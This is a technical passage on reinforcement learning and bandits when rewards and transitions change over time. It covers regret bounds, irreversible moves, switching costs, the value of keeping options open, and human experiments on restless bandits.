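Here S is the number of states and A is the number of actions per state. B_r and B_p are the variation budgets for rewards and transition probabilities. Moving all the probability from one next state to another uses 2 units of B_p. D is the largest diameter of the process in any round, a measure of how long the agent may need to get from one state to another.

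With two states, two actions, both budgets equal to 1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 93,000 times D. Once D reaches 11, the bound exceeds a million, which is the most an agent could lose. The recommended window is about 3,900 rounds. Even if the agent took the same action in all of them, its margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The theorem is therefore informative mainly for very long runs.

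As in bandit-over-bandit, a second algorithm can choose the window, and the bound then holds without knowledge of the budgets.

### Two easy crossings that look like a hard one

When a bandit algorithm pools old and new rewards from one arm, the average lies between the old and new means. Pooling old and new transitions can be more misleading. Cheung and colleagues construct an example with two states, which we can picture as two fishing grounds joined by an eastern and a western channel. At any time, one channel is open and the other is blocked, and a boat that tries the blocked one stays where it is. A boat that knows which channel is open can cross in one round, so the diameter is always 1.

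Suppose the open channel changes every 1,000 rounds, and the boat behaves as follows over a window of 4,000 rounds.

| Rounds | Open channel | Boat's position | Channel it tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Western | North | Eastern | Stays |
| 1,001 | Eastern | North | Eastern | Crosses |
| 1,002–2,000 | Eastern | South | Western | Stays |
| 2,001–3,000 | Western | South | Eastern | Stays |
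| 3,001 | Eastern | South | Eastern | Crosses |
| 3,002–4,000 | Eastern | North | Western | Stays |

From each side, the boat has crossed once in 1,001 attempts by the eastern channel and never in 999 attempts by the western channel. A crossing therefore takes about 1,000 rounds in the estimated process. The three changes use only 6 units of budget, however long the window is.

The margin of error makes this less severe, because the agent can assume a better chance of crossing than it has observed. With the settings above, crossing takes about four rounds in the most favorable plausible process. But the margin shrinks as the window grows, so this crossing time increases roughly with the square root of W, while the true crossing time stays at one round.

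The boat tries the blocked channel in all but two rounds, which would be odd unless staying put were the goal. The example shows that the usual proof fails for a plain sliding window, not that the method usually performs badly. The proof needs at least one plausible process with a small diameter. In a fixed environment, the true process almost certainly meets this requirement, but here the pooled data describe a process that never existed.

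### Widening the set

The remedy is to add a constant η to the margin for transition probabilities. If the dynamics change by at most η within a window, the current process belongs to the widened set, so the set contains a process with diameter at most D. If they change by more, the proof assumes the maximum loss in every affected round. Each of these larger changes uses more than η of the budget, so at most B_p/η of them can occur in separate windows, and the total loss from them is at most 2WB_p/η.

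Widening keeps the true process in the set during all the windows with slower drift, where even a small change could otherwise push it out. It does not make the channels in the example look easy to cross. The dynamics there change by far more than η, so the proof treats that window as lost.

A larger η also makes the agent too optimistic in every round, which adds about DηT to the regret. Ignoring D, this term balances the loss from written-off windows when η is about √(B_p W/T), which makes both about √(B_p W T). Noise adds about T/√W, so the best window length is of order √(T/B_p) and regret grows as T^(3/4). If noise and outdated data were the only sources of regret, the rate would be T^(2/3), as it is for bandits.

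Some environments don't need the extra optimism. In *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of the paper, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) consider the case where, for each pair of states, one particular action always has some minimum chance of moving from the first to the second. The channels violate this condition because each is blocked half the time. A shop that pays a fixed fee per order and controls its stock satisfies the condition under a mild assumption about demand.

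### The work of updating a plan

Whenever its estimates change, an agent in an MDP has to solve a new decision process, and a change in one state can alter the best action in almost every other state. When one arm of a bandit changes, the agent only has to compare that arm's mean with the others.

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, study the smallest possible change, which moves some probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. They consider processes with S states, A actions and H steps, and ask only for an approximate value of the starting state. In the worst case, the computing time per change, averaged over a long sequence of changes, is almost proportional to S × A × H, so updating the value may take almost as long as computing it from scratch. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps,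 that product is a billion.

The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that, roughly, no general method for finding an assignment that satisfies a logical formula is much faster than trying every assignment. The proof encodes many sets in a decision process whose optimal value is high only if one of them contains a given set. A few small changes to the process replace the given set with another. A fast way of updating values would therefore make it possible to check for containment, one given set after another, faster than the hypothesis allows.

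Adding a new action is much easier. It can only raise values, and the time needed depends on the horizon and the desired accuracy rather than on the number of states.

These are worst-case results, and many real problems have structure that makes updating easier. Still, they show that tracking can take a lot of computation even when the agent knows exactly what has changed. The rover with a limited number of updates had to ration its replanning to save energy, and an agent with a very large model may have to do the same to save computing time.

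### Where the proofs need a way back

The regret bound depends on the diameter D because D limits how much the values of two states can differ. If an agent can get from any state to any other within D rounds on average, and loses at most 1 in reward per round on the way, the values differ by at most about D. Cheung and colleagues use a looser limit of 2D. An error in the transition probabilities only affects which state comes next, so the resulting loss per round is at most 2D times the size of the error.

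The same limit applies when the agent changes its policy while in a bad state for the new one. With the settings above, it may change policy up to about 14,000 times in a million rounds. If the agent can't undo some move, D is infinite and the proof no longer limits either kind of loss.

Other regret bounds rely on different assumptions to the same effect.

| Assumption | What it requires | Lasting effect of a bad move |
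|---|---|---|
| Resets | The agent returns to a starting state after every H rounds | None beyond the current episode |
| Bounded diameter | Some policy leads from any state to any other in D rounds on average | A loss of at most about D |
| Mixing | Under every policy, the agent's starting state soon stops mattering | Fades whatever the agent does |

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a setting with resets and adds up the shortfall in each episode. With rewards between 0 and 1, even a disastrous first move therefore loses at most H, the number of steps in an episode. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes a bounded diameter at every step and compares the learner with the best time-dependent policy from the same starting state. This benchmark would penalize the loss of an option, but the bounded diameter rules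 out such losses. According to *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), a finite diameter is a fairly standard assumption even for fixed environments.

Mixing is a much stronger assumption. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) requires that, under every policy and in every environment, the influence of the starting state is at most mρ^k after k rounds, with ρ below 1. With m = 1 and ρ = 0.9, it is at most about 0.5% after 50 rounds. The fishing boat from the start of this report can cross in 1.1 days on average, but it violates this assumption because its starting point matters forever under the policy of never crossing.

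Jali and colleagues' proof compares the agent's path with an imaginary path on which the policy and the environment stopped changing a few rounds ago. Because of mixing, the influence of the starting state fades on the imaginary path, and the drift over so few rounds is too small to move the two paths far apart. This gives a bound of order √(SA) × V^(1/6) × T^(5/6), where V is the combined budget for rewards and transitions. In the example with two states and two actions, the bound is about 224,000, ignoring constants. A lower bound they quote gives about 20,000 for any algorithm. They attribute the gap to their analysis rather than to the problem. As printed, their algorithm also puts the agent in a random state at every restart, which is a reset too.

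*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) assumes mixing and proves a regret bound even when an adversary chooses the transition probabilities. For restless bandits, *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) similarly assumes that in every episode, each arm has some chance of visiting every state and receiving every action there. The woman in the earlier example who never listens again once she stops would violate this assumption.

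### Two rooms without exits

If moves can't be undone, dynamic regret can grow in proportion to T even when the agent knows almost everything about the problem. Suppose an agent starts in a hall where the reward is u per round, with u less than 1. It can enter either of two rooms but can never leave the one it enters. The reward in both rooms is 1 per round for the first half of the run. Then the reward in one room, chosen by a fair coin flip, drops to 0, while the reward in the other stays at 1. The agent knows these rules and will see how the coin lands, but can't predict it.

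An agent that knew the result in advance would enter the right room at once and earn T, ignoring the time it takes to enter. The two sensible plans for an agent that doesn't know are:

- Enter a room at once. The agent earns T/2 in the first half and, with probability 1/2, another T/2 in the second. Its average total is 3T/4, so it loses T/4.
- Wait in the hall until the coin lands. The agent earns uT/2 in the hall and T/2 in the room that still pays, so it loses (1 − u)T/2.

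Waiting and then entering before the coin toss is worse than entering at once, because the agent gives up 1 − u in each round of waiting and still takes the same gamble. Waiting beyond the toss also adds to the loss, and choosing between plans at random averages their losses. Every agent therefore loses at least the smaller of T/4 and (1 − u)T/2 on average, and both grow in proportion to T. Waiting until the toss is better than entering at once only if u exceeds 1/2. With u = 0.8 and a million rounds, waiting until the toss loses 100,000 and entering at once loses 250,000.

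This environment hardly changes by the measures used so far. The transition probabilities stay constant, and one reward falls by 1 at a single breakpoint. The formula √(KST) gives a regret of only about 2,000 for a two-armed bandit with one breakpoint. If the agent could walk from one room to the other in D rounds, entering immediately would lose just D/2 on average.

The choice of benchmark can hide the problem, because some work compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that this does not penalize earlier disasters. An agent trapped in the room that stopped giving rewards has no regret by that measure, because nothing it could do there would help. The agent that waited in the hall still has a regret of (1 − u)T/2, so entering at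 once scores better even when u is 0.99.

### Learning when some moves are final

A learner can fail in an unknown environment even if the environment never changes. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't guarantee a good result.

The proposed solution is to give the agent a mentor. The agent asks for help whenever its current state is too different from the states in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. If similar states call for similar actions and the mentor's possible policies meet some further conditions, the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for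 one dimension and 534,000 for ten. The agent also needs a reliable way to judge how similar two states are.

The dynamics in this model are fixed. A mentor who couldn't predict the coin would not solve the two-room problem either, since the agent would only learn to do as well as the mentor.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent request a reset after it gets stuck, for example when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. The agent learns to recognize such irreversible states, assigns them a very low value, and asks for help when it classifies its current state as one. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible until the next reset, so a binary search can find the first one among 10,000 states with about 14 labels from the supervisor. On simulated tasks with objects, the agent needed around 100 interventions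 in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. If the dynamics drifted, however, a state that was safe during training could become a trap, and the agent would have to relearn which states to avoid.

Other results weaken the assumptions without outside help, but several also concern fixed environments. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) allows some states to be unreachable, but the agent starts in a region where it can move freely. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) replaces mixing with the weaker condition that each policy eventually leads to one set of states, wherever the agent starts. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) assumes that the agent can permanently lose access only to states it would eventually leave under any fixed policy.

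In their work on forecasts, Zhang and colleagues redefine the diameter for changing environments. Their definition requires only that the agent can reach whichever state is best at the time it arrives. The agent may therefore permanently lose access to some states, provided they never become the best. The two rooms don't meet even this weaker requirement, because an agent in the wrong room can never reach the right one.

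Experiments often let agents return to an earlier state too. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most common benchmarks consist of episodes, and that researchers often split naturally continuing tasks such as Minecraft into episodes for training. Some newer tests, such as EARL, make resets rare. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), EARL tests whether agents can learn and recover on their own in particular control tasks, but not whether they keep adapting when their objective changes without notice.

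### What a finite diameter implies about hedging

In environments with a finite diameter, an agent can gain only a limited amount by preparing for change. Cheung and colleagues prove that no policy, even one designed for the exact changes to come, can earn more than their benchmark by over

4(D + 1) √((B_r + 2DB_p)T).

With D = 2, both budgets equal to 1 and a million rounds, this is about 27,000, or 2.7% of the highest possible reward. If the budgets and D stay fixed, both this percentage and the learner's average regret shrink toward zero as the run gets longer. In a long enough run, an agent therefore loses almost nothing per round by treating its current estimates as permanent.

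This conclusion depends on the agent being able to return from any state with a limited loss of reward. The regret bounds do not show that an optimal agent would neglect to keep its options open, because they rely on the assumption that it can never permanently lose one.

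## Costly and irreversible moves: when keeping options open beats tracking

A small model shows when an agent should prepare for change if moves are costly or irreversible. Site A yields a reward of 1 per round in mode A and 0 in mode B, and site B does the reverse. A hub yields h < 1 per round in both modes. The mode flips between rounds with probability q ≤ 1/2. The agent knows all these numbers and sees the current mode before it chooses where to go, so it has nothing to explore, and any reason to hedge must come from the cost or irreversibility of moving.

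### Moves that cost something

If moves are free, the agent goes to whichever site currently gives the reward and earns 1 in every round. The hub is never worth visiting, even if the mode flips every other round.

Now suppose that each move costs c. A tracker moves after every flip, so it earns 1 − qc per round on average. The hub is better once

qc > 1 − h.

With h = 0.7 and c = 2, the hub beats tracking when q exceeds 0.15. At q = 0.3, the tracker earns 0.4. If h is below 0.5, the hub is irrelevant, and the alternative to tracking is to stay at one site forever, which earns 0.5.

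A snapshot planner assumes that a rewarding site will stay rewarding forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it therefore values the site's extra 0.3 per round at 3. That exceeds the penalty of 2, so the planner leaves the hub no matter how often the mode flips.

The hub's advantage is that its reward doesn't depend on the mode, so an agent there never has to respond to a flip. It does not keep more places within reach, since every place is one move from every other. The best choice also depends on where the agent already is. At q = 0.3, an agent at the hub should stay there, but an agent at a site that is currently yielding reward should stay until the next flip and only then move to the hub for good. It has to incur the cost of that move sooner or later, and in the meantime it earns 1 instead of 0.7.

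### When switching is also the way to learn

A bandit agent has to switch arms to compare them, so a switching cost also penalizes gathering information. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that when rewards may follow any pattern, a penalty of 1 per switch raises the lowest static regret an agent can guarantee from order √(KT) to order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from logarithms. For two arms and a million rounds, that is an increase from about 1,400 to 12,600, ignoring constants.

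The proof uses an environment in which one arm is always better than the others by a small gap ε, and all the arms share a component that drifts up and down. An agent that stays with one arm sees this component move but can't tell whether it has the good arm. It learns about the gap only by comparing rewards from before and after a switch. The shared component adds noise to each comparison, so the agent needs on the order of 1/ε² switches to find the better arm. If it doesn't find it, it loses about εT over T rounds. The loss from switching equals this loss when ε = T^(−1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 and the agent needs about 10,000 switches.

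The difficult part of the proof is constructing the common component. Dekel and colleagues set its value in round t by taking the value from an earlier round and adding fresh noise. They find the earlier round by changing the last 1 in the binary form of t to a 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. In a million rounds no value is the sum of more than 20 noise terms, so the component stays within the range from 0 to 1, which an ordinary random walk would soon leave. Each switch still reveals little. If the component were only fresh noise in every round, the agent could stay with one arm and average the noise away.

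The best arm in this environment never changes. In the simulations by Min and Russo described at the start, a component common to both arms hardly affected performance, because the agent could alternate between the arms freely. With a switching cost, even a change that doesn't affect which arm is best can substantially lower performance, because it hides the difference between the arms.

The higher rate requires both limited feedback and changing rewards. An agent that sees every arm's reward in every round can keep its regret to order √(T log K) despite the switching cost. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) reports that if the mean rewards are constant, about K log log T switches are enough for near-optimal regret. Ignoring constants, that is around five switches for two arms and a million rounds. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*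 (2025) finds that the best long-run regret in bandits with constant mean rewards doesn't depend on the switching cost.

When rewards can follow any pattern, even a very small switching cost matters. According to *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (2021), regret over T rounds with K arms and a cost of c per switch is at least of order (cK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(KT). With two arms and a million rounds, the first term is larger when c exceeds about 0.0014.

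The simplest way to switch less often is to play one arm for a block of rounds. With the numbers above, blocks of 79 rounds keep both the switching costs and the other losses near 12,600. Until recently this was the best known method. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that an agent can reduce regret by a further factor of order log^(2/3)(2 + T/K), which is about 5.6 here, and that no agent can do better by more than a constant factor. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within each block and compares average rewards over 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on either side of a switch. This gives the most weight to the rounds next to the switch, when the common component has had the least time to move. The algorithm also switches briefly to another arm and back, and is more likely to do so after a poor result.

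A bandit with switching costs is also a decision process whose state is the last arm played. The agent can reach any state from any other in one round, so the diameter is 1, but regret still grows as T^(2/3). A finite diameter limits the loss from each move, but an agent that must move often to stay informed can still lose a lot in total.

Switching costs also make it harder to track a changing target. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) studies agents that see the whole loss function after each choice. One standard method for avoiding unnecessary switches has regret proportional to T if it never restarts, even when the reference agent changes its choice only once. The proposed remedy combines copies of the method that restart at many time scales, much as MASTER does.

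### Why index rules fail

Banks and Sundaram (1994) proved in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* that when switching is costly, no index rule like that of Gittins and Jones is optimal in general, even if an arm's index may depend on whether the agent is currently using it.

Suppose a worker has a steady job that pays 0.65 a day, the discount factor is 0.9, and starting a new job costs 1. Staying is worth 6.5, and switching to a steady job that pays 0.75 is worth 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, so the worker is indifferent. This is true whether returning to the old job is free or costs 2, because the worker would never return. An index must therefore give the old job the same number in both cases.

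Now replace the second job with an untried one that pays either 1 every day or 0 every day, with equal probability, and reveals which on the first day. If returning is free, trying it is worth

−1 + 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.5) = 6.9,

so the worker should try it. If returning costs 2, the same sum gives 6.0, and the worker should stay. The untried job would need a number both higher and lower than that of the old one. Banks and Sundaram show that index rules can fail even if every switch costs the same amount. They note that an optimal index does exist in a closely related problem, where the agent pays only the first time it uses each arm. In that case leaving an arm doesn't put a price on coming back.

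### Moves that are final

Return to the sites and the hub, and suppose that moves are free but the agent can never leave a site once it enters. It discounts rewards by 0.9 per round. If it enters a site that is paying now, the site will also be paying k rounds later with probability 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 2q)^k. The discounted sum of these probabilities is the value of entering,

5 + 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.8q).

| Chance of a flip per round | Value of entering a paying site |
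|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 8.7 |
| 0.05 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 |

Staying at the hub forever is worth 10h, which is 7 when h = 0.7, so staying is better than entering once q exceeds 1/12. A snapshot planner would value entry at 10 and enter regardless of q.

The agent gains nothing here by staying at the hub to keep its options open. Whenever it considers entering a site, one of the sites is yielding reward and the chance of a flip is the same as before, so the value of entering never changes. If staying at the hub is optimal now, it will always be optimal, and the agent would do just as well if both sites closed. Frequent flips make a permanent commitment less valuable, but they give the agent no reason to postpone it.

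This is easier to see with a poorer hub, using h = 0.5 and q = 0.2. Entering at once is worth 6.09, while waiting one round and then entering whichever site is paying is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.09 = 5.98. If it waited, the agent would see the new mode before committing, but it would then know no more about later rounds than it knows now.

### Waiting for the change to stop

Waiting becomes valuable if the uncertainty will end. Keep h = 0.5, and suppose that in each round there is a probability of 0.1 that the mode freezes permanently as it is. Otherwise it flips with probability 0.2 as before. Once the mode has frozen, the agent can enter the right site and collect 10. The value W of waiting for this satisfies

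W = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × W),

which gives 7.37. If the agent enters a paying site at once, the mode may freeze in its favor or against it, and the value is 6.85. It should therefore wait, although the hub alone is worth only 5. The remaining 2.37 is the value of being able to choose later.

| Chance of freezing per round | Enter at once | Wait for the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.09 | 5.00 |
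| 0.02 | 6.25 | 5.76 |
| 0.1 | 6.85 | 7.37 |
| 0.3 | 7.97 | 8.65 |
| 0.8 | 9.60 | 9.39 |

Waiting is best when the chance of freezing is between about 0.046 and 0.68. Below that range, the agent would have to wait too long. Above it, the mode will probably freeze before it flips, so the agent already has a good idea of which site to choose. The two-room example in the previous section had the same structure, with a single coin toss resolving all the uncertainty.

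Economists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1970s. The OECD credits Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) with the concept of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. The model with endless flips offers no chance to learn more. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, likewise relate the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive.

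Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, analyzes a firm that expects one tax reform but doesn't know the new rate. The firm can't sell capital once it has invested, but it can store investment projects for later. Stokey proves that the best response always includes a period in which the firm holds back both projects and cash, then uses them up in a burst of investment after the reform. The delay is short if the firm is nearly certain of the new rate, and it starts late if the reform is far away. If the reform date is random, the result still holds as long as the reform is likely enough to come soon, a condition that corresponds to the lower limit of 0.046 above. The projects must also belong to one firm, because if rivals could take them immediately, competition to be first would rule out any delay.

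An agent can gain from waiting even if the world never stops changing, but only if what it learns stays true for long enough after it commits. Stokey describes two earlier models where this happens. In Bernanke (1983), a new distribution of investment opportunities replaces the old one at random dates, and investors learn about it slowly. They may stop investing for a while after each replacement because they expect to know more soon. In McDonald and Siegel (1986), the expected return on a project keeps moving according to a known random process, and the firm waits until the return is high enough. When movements tend to last, the firm can learn from them about the distant future as well as the next round. The agent in the site model can't learn about the distant future from a flip, because later flips soon wipe out its effect.

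### Paying to keep an option

The calculations so far assume that the agent can keep its options open at the hub for free. Suppose instead that it must pay a fee every round to keep the sites open until the freeze. With a 0.1 chance of freezing, a fee of 0.1 is just enough to make entering a site immediately better than waiting.

Forand studied such fees in a draft, *Experimentation with Costly Project Maintenance* (2010), and later in *Keeping your options open* (2015), using a bandit in which a firm has two research projects. Each project is either good, meaning it eventually succeeds if the firm works on it, or bad, meaning it never succeeds. The search ends at the first success. The firm works on one project at a time and must either pay to maintain the other, for example by retaining its specialists, or discard it permanently.

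If the firm can't discard either project, it should always work on the one more likely to be good. Forand proves that if the firm can discard projects, it should drop the weaker one immediately when maintenance is expensive enough. Otherwise, in some cases it should give the weaker project one last chance by working on it first, then discard it if it fails.

A simplified example shows why. Project A is good with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.4. Each trial of a good project succeeds half the time, a success is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Trials are free, but maintaining the idle project costs 0.05 per round. The firm's main choices are worth the following.

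| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Discard B and work on A | 0.455 |
| Try A first, keep B, and act optimally afterwards | 0.463 |
| Try B once, discard it if it fails, then work on A | 0.477 |

If the firm starts with A, it has to pay to maintain B until A has failed often enough to make B worth trying, whereas if it starts with B, it needs to maintain A for only one round. Without the fee, it should start with A. If the fee were above about 0.073, the firm would do better to discard B at once than to try it one last time.

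The projects here don't change over time, but the same reasoning applies to an arm that might improve. The re-testing schedules in earlier sections assume that an abandoned arm stays available for free, but an agent that must pay to keep an arm available has a reason to test it early and then let it go.

### Nearby and distant options

Some environments offer many options that take time to reach, while others offer fewer options that are all close by. For example, in a ring of nine states the agent can stay or step to a neighbor, while in a group of four states it can go from any state to any other in one step. Every state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent sees all the rewards before each move.

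The highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. If the rewards never change, the agent walks to the best state and stays there. In the long run it earns 0.9 per round in the ring and 0.8 in the group of four. If new rewards replace the old ones in every round, only the states within one step matter. The ring has three of those and the group has four, so the agent earns 0.75 in the ring and still 0.8 in the group.

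| Rewards | Ring of nine | Group of four |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| New in every round | 0.75 | 0.8 |

Suppose instead that all the rewards change together with probability q per round. An agent in the ring that simply heads for the best state spends at most 1.33 rounds on the way on average and loses 0.45 in each. It therefore earns at least 0.9 − 0.6q, so the ring remains better if the rewards last more than six rounds on average. When they change much faster, the agent rarely benefits from heading for a distant state, because that state's reward has changed by the time the agent arrives.

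Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind for fixed rewards in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward must choose between two regions it can never leave, and the first contains a copy of every long-run possibility in the second. Of all the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states, at least as many make the first region optimal as make the second optimal. If thirteen different rewards are assigned to the states in the ring and the group of four, the highest is in the ring in 9 out of every 13 assignments. But each agent in this theorem knows its rewards, which never change, and goes straight to the best state. It gives up nothing, so it isn't hedging, and the result doesn't hold for rewards that change in every round, where the group of four is better. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence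 and power-seeking*, objects that such counts are little help in predicting what a particular agent will do. The counts also depend on which states are treated as different. If all nine states in the ring always had the same reward, the ring would be worth only 0.5 on average.

An agent whose rewards change in every round may have a reason to keep its options open even if it can undo every move. In an example with three states in a line, the agent can stay or move one step, so it can choose among all three states from the middle but only two from either end. Pure tracking, which always takes the highest reward within reach, earns 0.702 per round. The best policy chooses the middle unless an end's reward is at least 0.07 higher, because the middle gives it a wider choice in the next round. It sometimes gives up immediate reward to keep its options open, which a patient agent would have no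 reason to do if rewards were fixed. The best policy earns 0.705 per round, less than half a percent more than pure tracking.

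## What people and trained agents do when payoffs change

People often give up reward to keep an option from disappearing, even an option they have little use for. When every option stays available, they mostly track current payoffs and occasionally re-test the alternatives.

### People on drifting arms

Researchers often study responses to changing payoffs with a four-armed bandit whose mean rewards drift. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 300-round version in which the arms' mean rewards start at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In every round, each mean moves 1.6% of the way back toward 50 and then takes a random step. Without the random steps, an arm's distance from 50 would halve in about 42 rounds, so players have time to use what they learn from trying an arm.

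Psychologists often model the player's learning with a Kalman filter. It keeps two numbers for each arm, an estimate of its mean reward and the variance of that estimate. Before each round, the filter adds the variance of one random step to every arm's variance, because every mean may have moved. When the player receives a reward from an arm, the filter computes

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reward − old estimate),

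K = variance of the estimate / (variance of the estimate + variance of the noise),

and multiplies that arm's variance by 1 − K. Many simpler models use the same K, or learning rate, for every arm in every round. In a Kalman filter, K is higher for an arm that the player has neglected, since the old estimate is less reliable.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the random steps have a standard deviation of 3, and we ignore the pull toward 50, K settles at 0.52 for an arm that the player chooses every round. If the player leaves the arm and returns ten rounds later, K is 0.86, so the new reward largely replaces the old estimate.

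The filter describes only learning, so the model also needs a rule for choosing. Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015), in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, compared several models of how people choose between options whose average rewards change. They found evidence that a substantial number of participants considered how likely each option was to be the best, as in Thompson sampling. With the numbers above, suppose a player keeps choosing an arm with an estimate of 60 while another has an estimate of 50. Thompson sampling picks the second arm with probability 8% three rounds after it was last played, 18% after ten rounds and 32% after 50.

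According to *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, a Kalman filter usually describes choices in restless bandits better than a constant learning rate does. It did not in the paper's own data, which came from a more complicated task with two choices in sequence.

Even when Thompson sampling fits people's choices well, those choices may not be optimal, because Thompson sampling can explore far too much when information expires quickly, as the coin examples showed. People may also assume that payoffs are changing when they are fixed. Zhang and Yu (2013) found in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* that, in a bandit with fixed payoffs, a model that gradually forgets and plans only a short way ahead predicted people's choices better than optimal Bayesian learning did.

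### Noticing a sudden change

Some changes are easy to follow. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a task in which one of two options always gave a reward and the other never did, and the two swapped periodically. A missing reward meant the options had swapped, so the best policy was to switch immediately. The 32 human participants typically did so after one error, while three macaques needed several more trials.

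Noise makes changes much harder to detect. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, used six arms, each blue or red. Blue arms paid 1, 0 or −1 Swiss francs, and red arms paid 2, 0 or −2. The probabilities of these payoffs jumped without notice, more often for red arms than for blue. They jumped at the same time for all arms of the same color.

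In one group, participants knew that the probabilities could jump but not when or how often. A Bayesian model that forgets faster when there is evidence of a jump described their choices better than a standard learning rule. In two other groups, the instructions did not mention jumps, and the Bayesian model no longer did better. Questionnaires afterward showed that these participants had not realized the probabilities could jump. People may need to know that sudden change is possible before they can recognize it in noisy payoffs.

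The informed participants also tended to avoid arms they knew little about. Avoiding them would lose reward on average if the arms were otherwise equally good, because information can't make an optimal player worse off. But the loss may be small if the information soon goes out of date. In a related task in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, red arms switched between positive and negative average payoffs with probability 1/4 per round, and blue arms did so with probability 1/16. A red arm that is good now will be good two rounds later with probability 0.63, compared with 0.88 for a blue arm, so a player gains much less by exploring the red arms.

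By contrast, *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* reports that participants generally favored uncertain options, as several studies of restless bandits also found. The difference may depend on the task or the individuals.

### Options that vanish

In all these experiments, a neglected arm stays available, so a player can hedge only by re-testing. *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) gave players another reason to return to an arm. In some games, an arm vanished permanently if the player left it unchosen for 15 rounds. The 700 participants played games of 50 choices among six arms, with payoffs changing at one of three speeds.

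To keep all six options, a player has to choose options other than the favorite at least five times in every 15 choices. People kept the following numbers of options on average.

| | Slowest change | Intermediate | Fastest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Experiment 2, with unbounded rewards | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

In the first experiment, people kept more options when payoffs changed faster, as a player should if faster change makes neglected options more likely to become useful. In the second experiment, the speed of change had no clear effect on how many options people kept.

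This contrast could be reasonable. Suppose two options start level and their mean rewards follow unbounded random walks. If the walks become twice as fast, later movements double, but so does the gap that has already opened. At any speed above zero, the option that is ahead after 25 rounds is behind after 50 with probability 1/4. If the rewards must stay within a fixed range, the gap can't keep growing in proportion to speed, and faster change brings that probability closer to 1/2. Keeping extra options at higher speeds is then useful in the first experiment but not in the second. This argument assumes similar starting values, and participants may not have reasoned this way.

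Navarro and colleagues compared people with a model that combines a Kalman filter and Thompson sampling. When options could vanish, people ended a game with three or four left, while the model ended with one or two. People also chose good options less often than the model did.

However, the model is not an optimal benchmark, because it does not account for options disappearing. It chooses each option only according to the chance that the option is the best one now. If that chance is low, the option usually disappears, even if it is likely to become the best later. An optimal player would also count the value of being able to return to an option, and might therefore keep more options available than the model does.

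A rough calculation shows when it pays to save an option. Suppose an option is 10 points behind the favorite and will vanish unless the player chooses it now. Choosing it once loses 10 points. If it later moves 10 points ahead, the player gains 10 points in every round spent on it. Saving the option therefore pays if

chance of overtaking × rounds in which the player could then use it > 1.

With 15 such rounds, a 7% chance is enough, but with two rounds the chance must be above 50%. A sensible player may therefore save several options early in a game that a Thompson sampler would abandon, though doing so near the end would usually reduce the player's reward.

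### Doors that shrink

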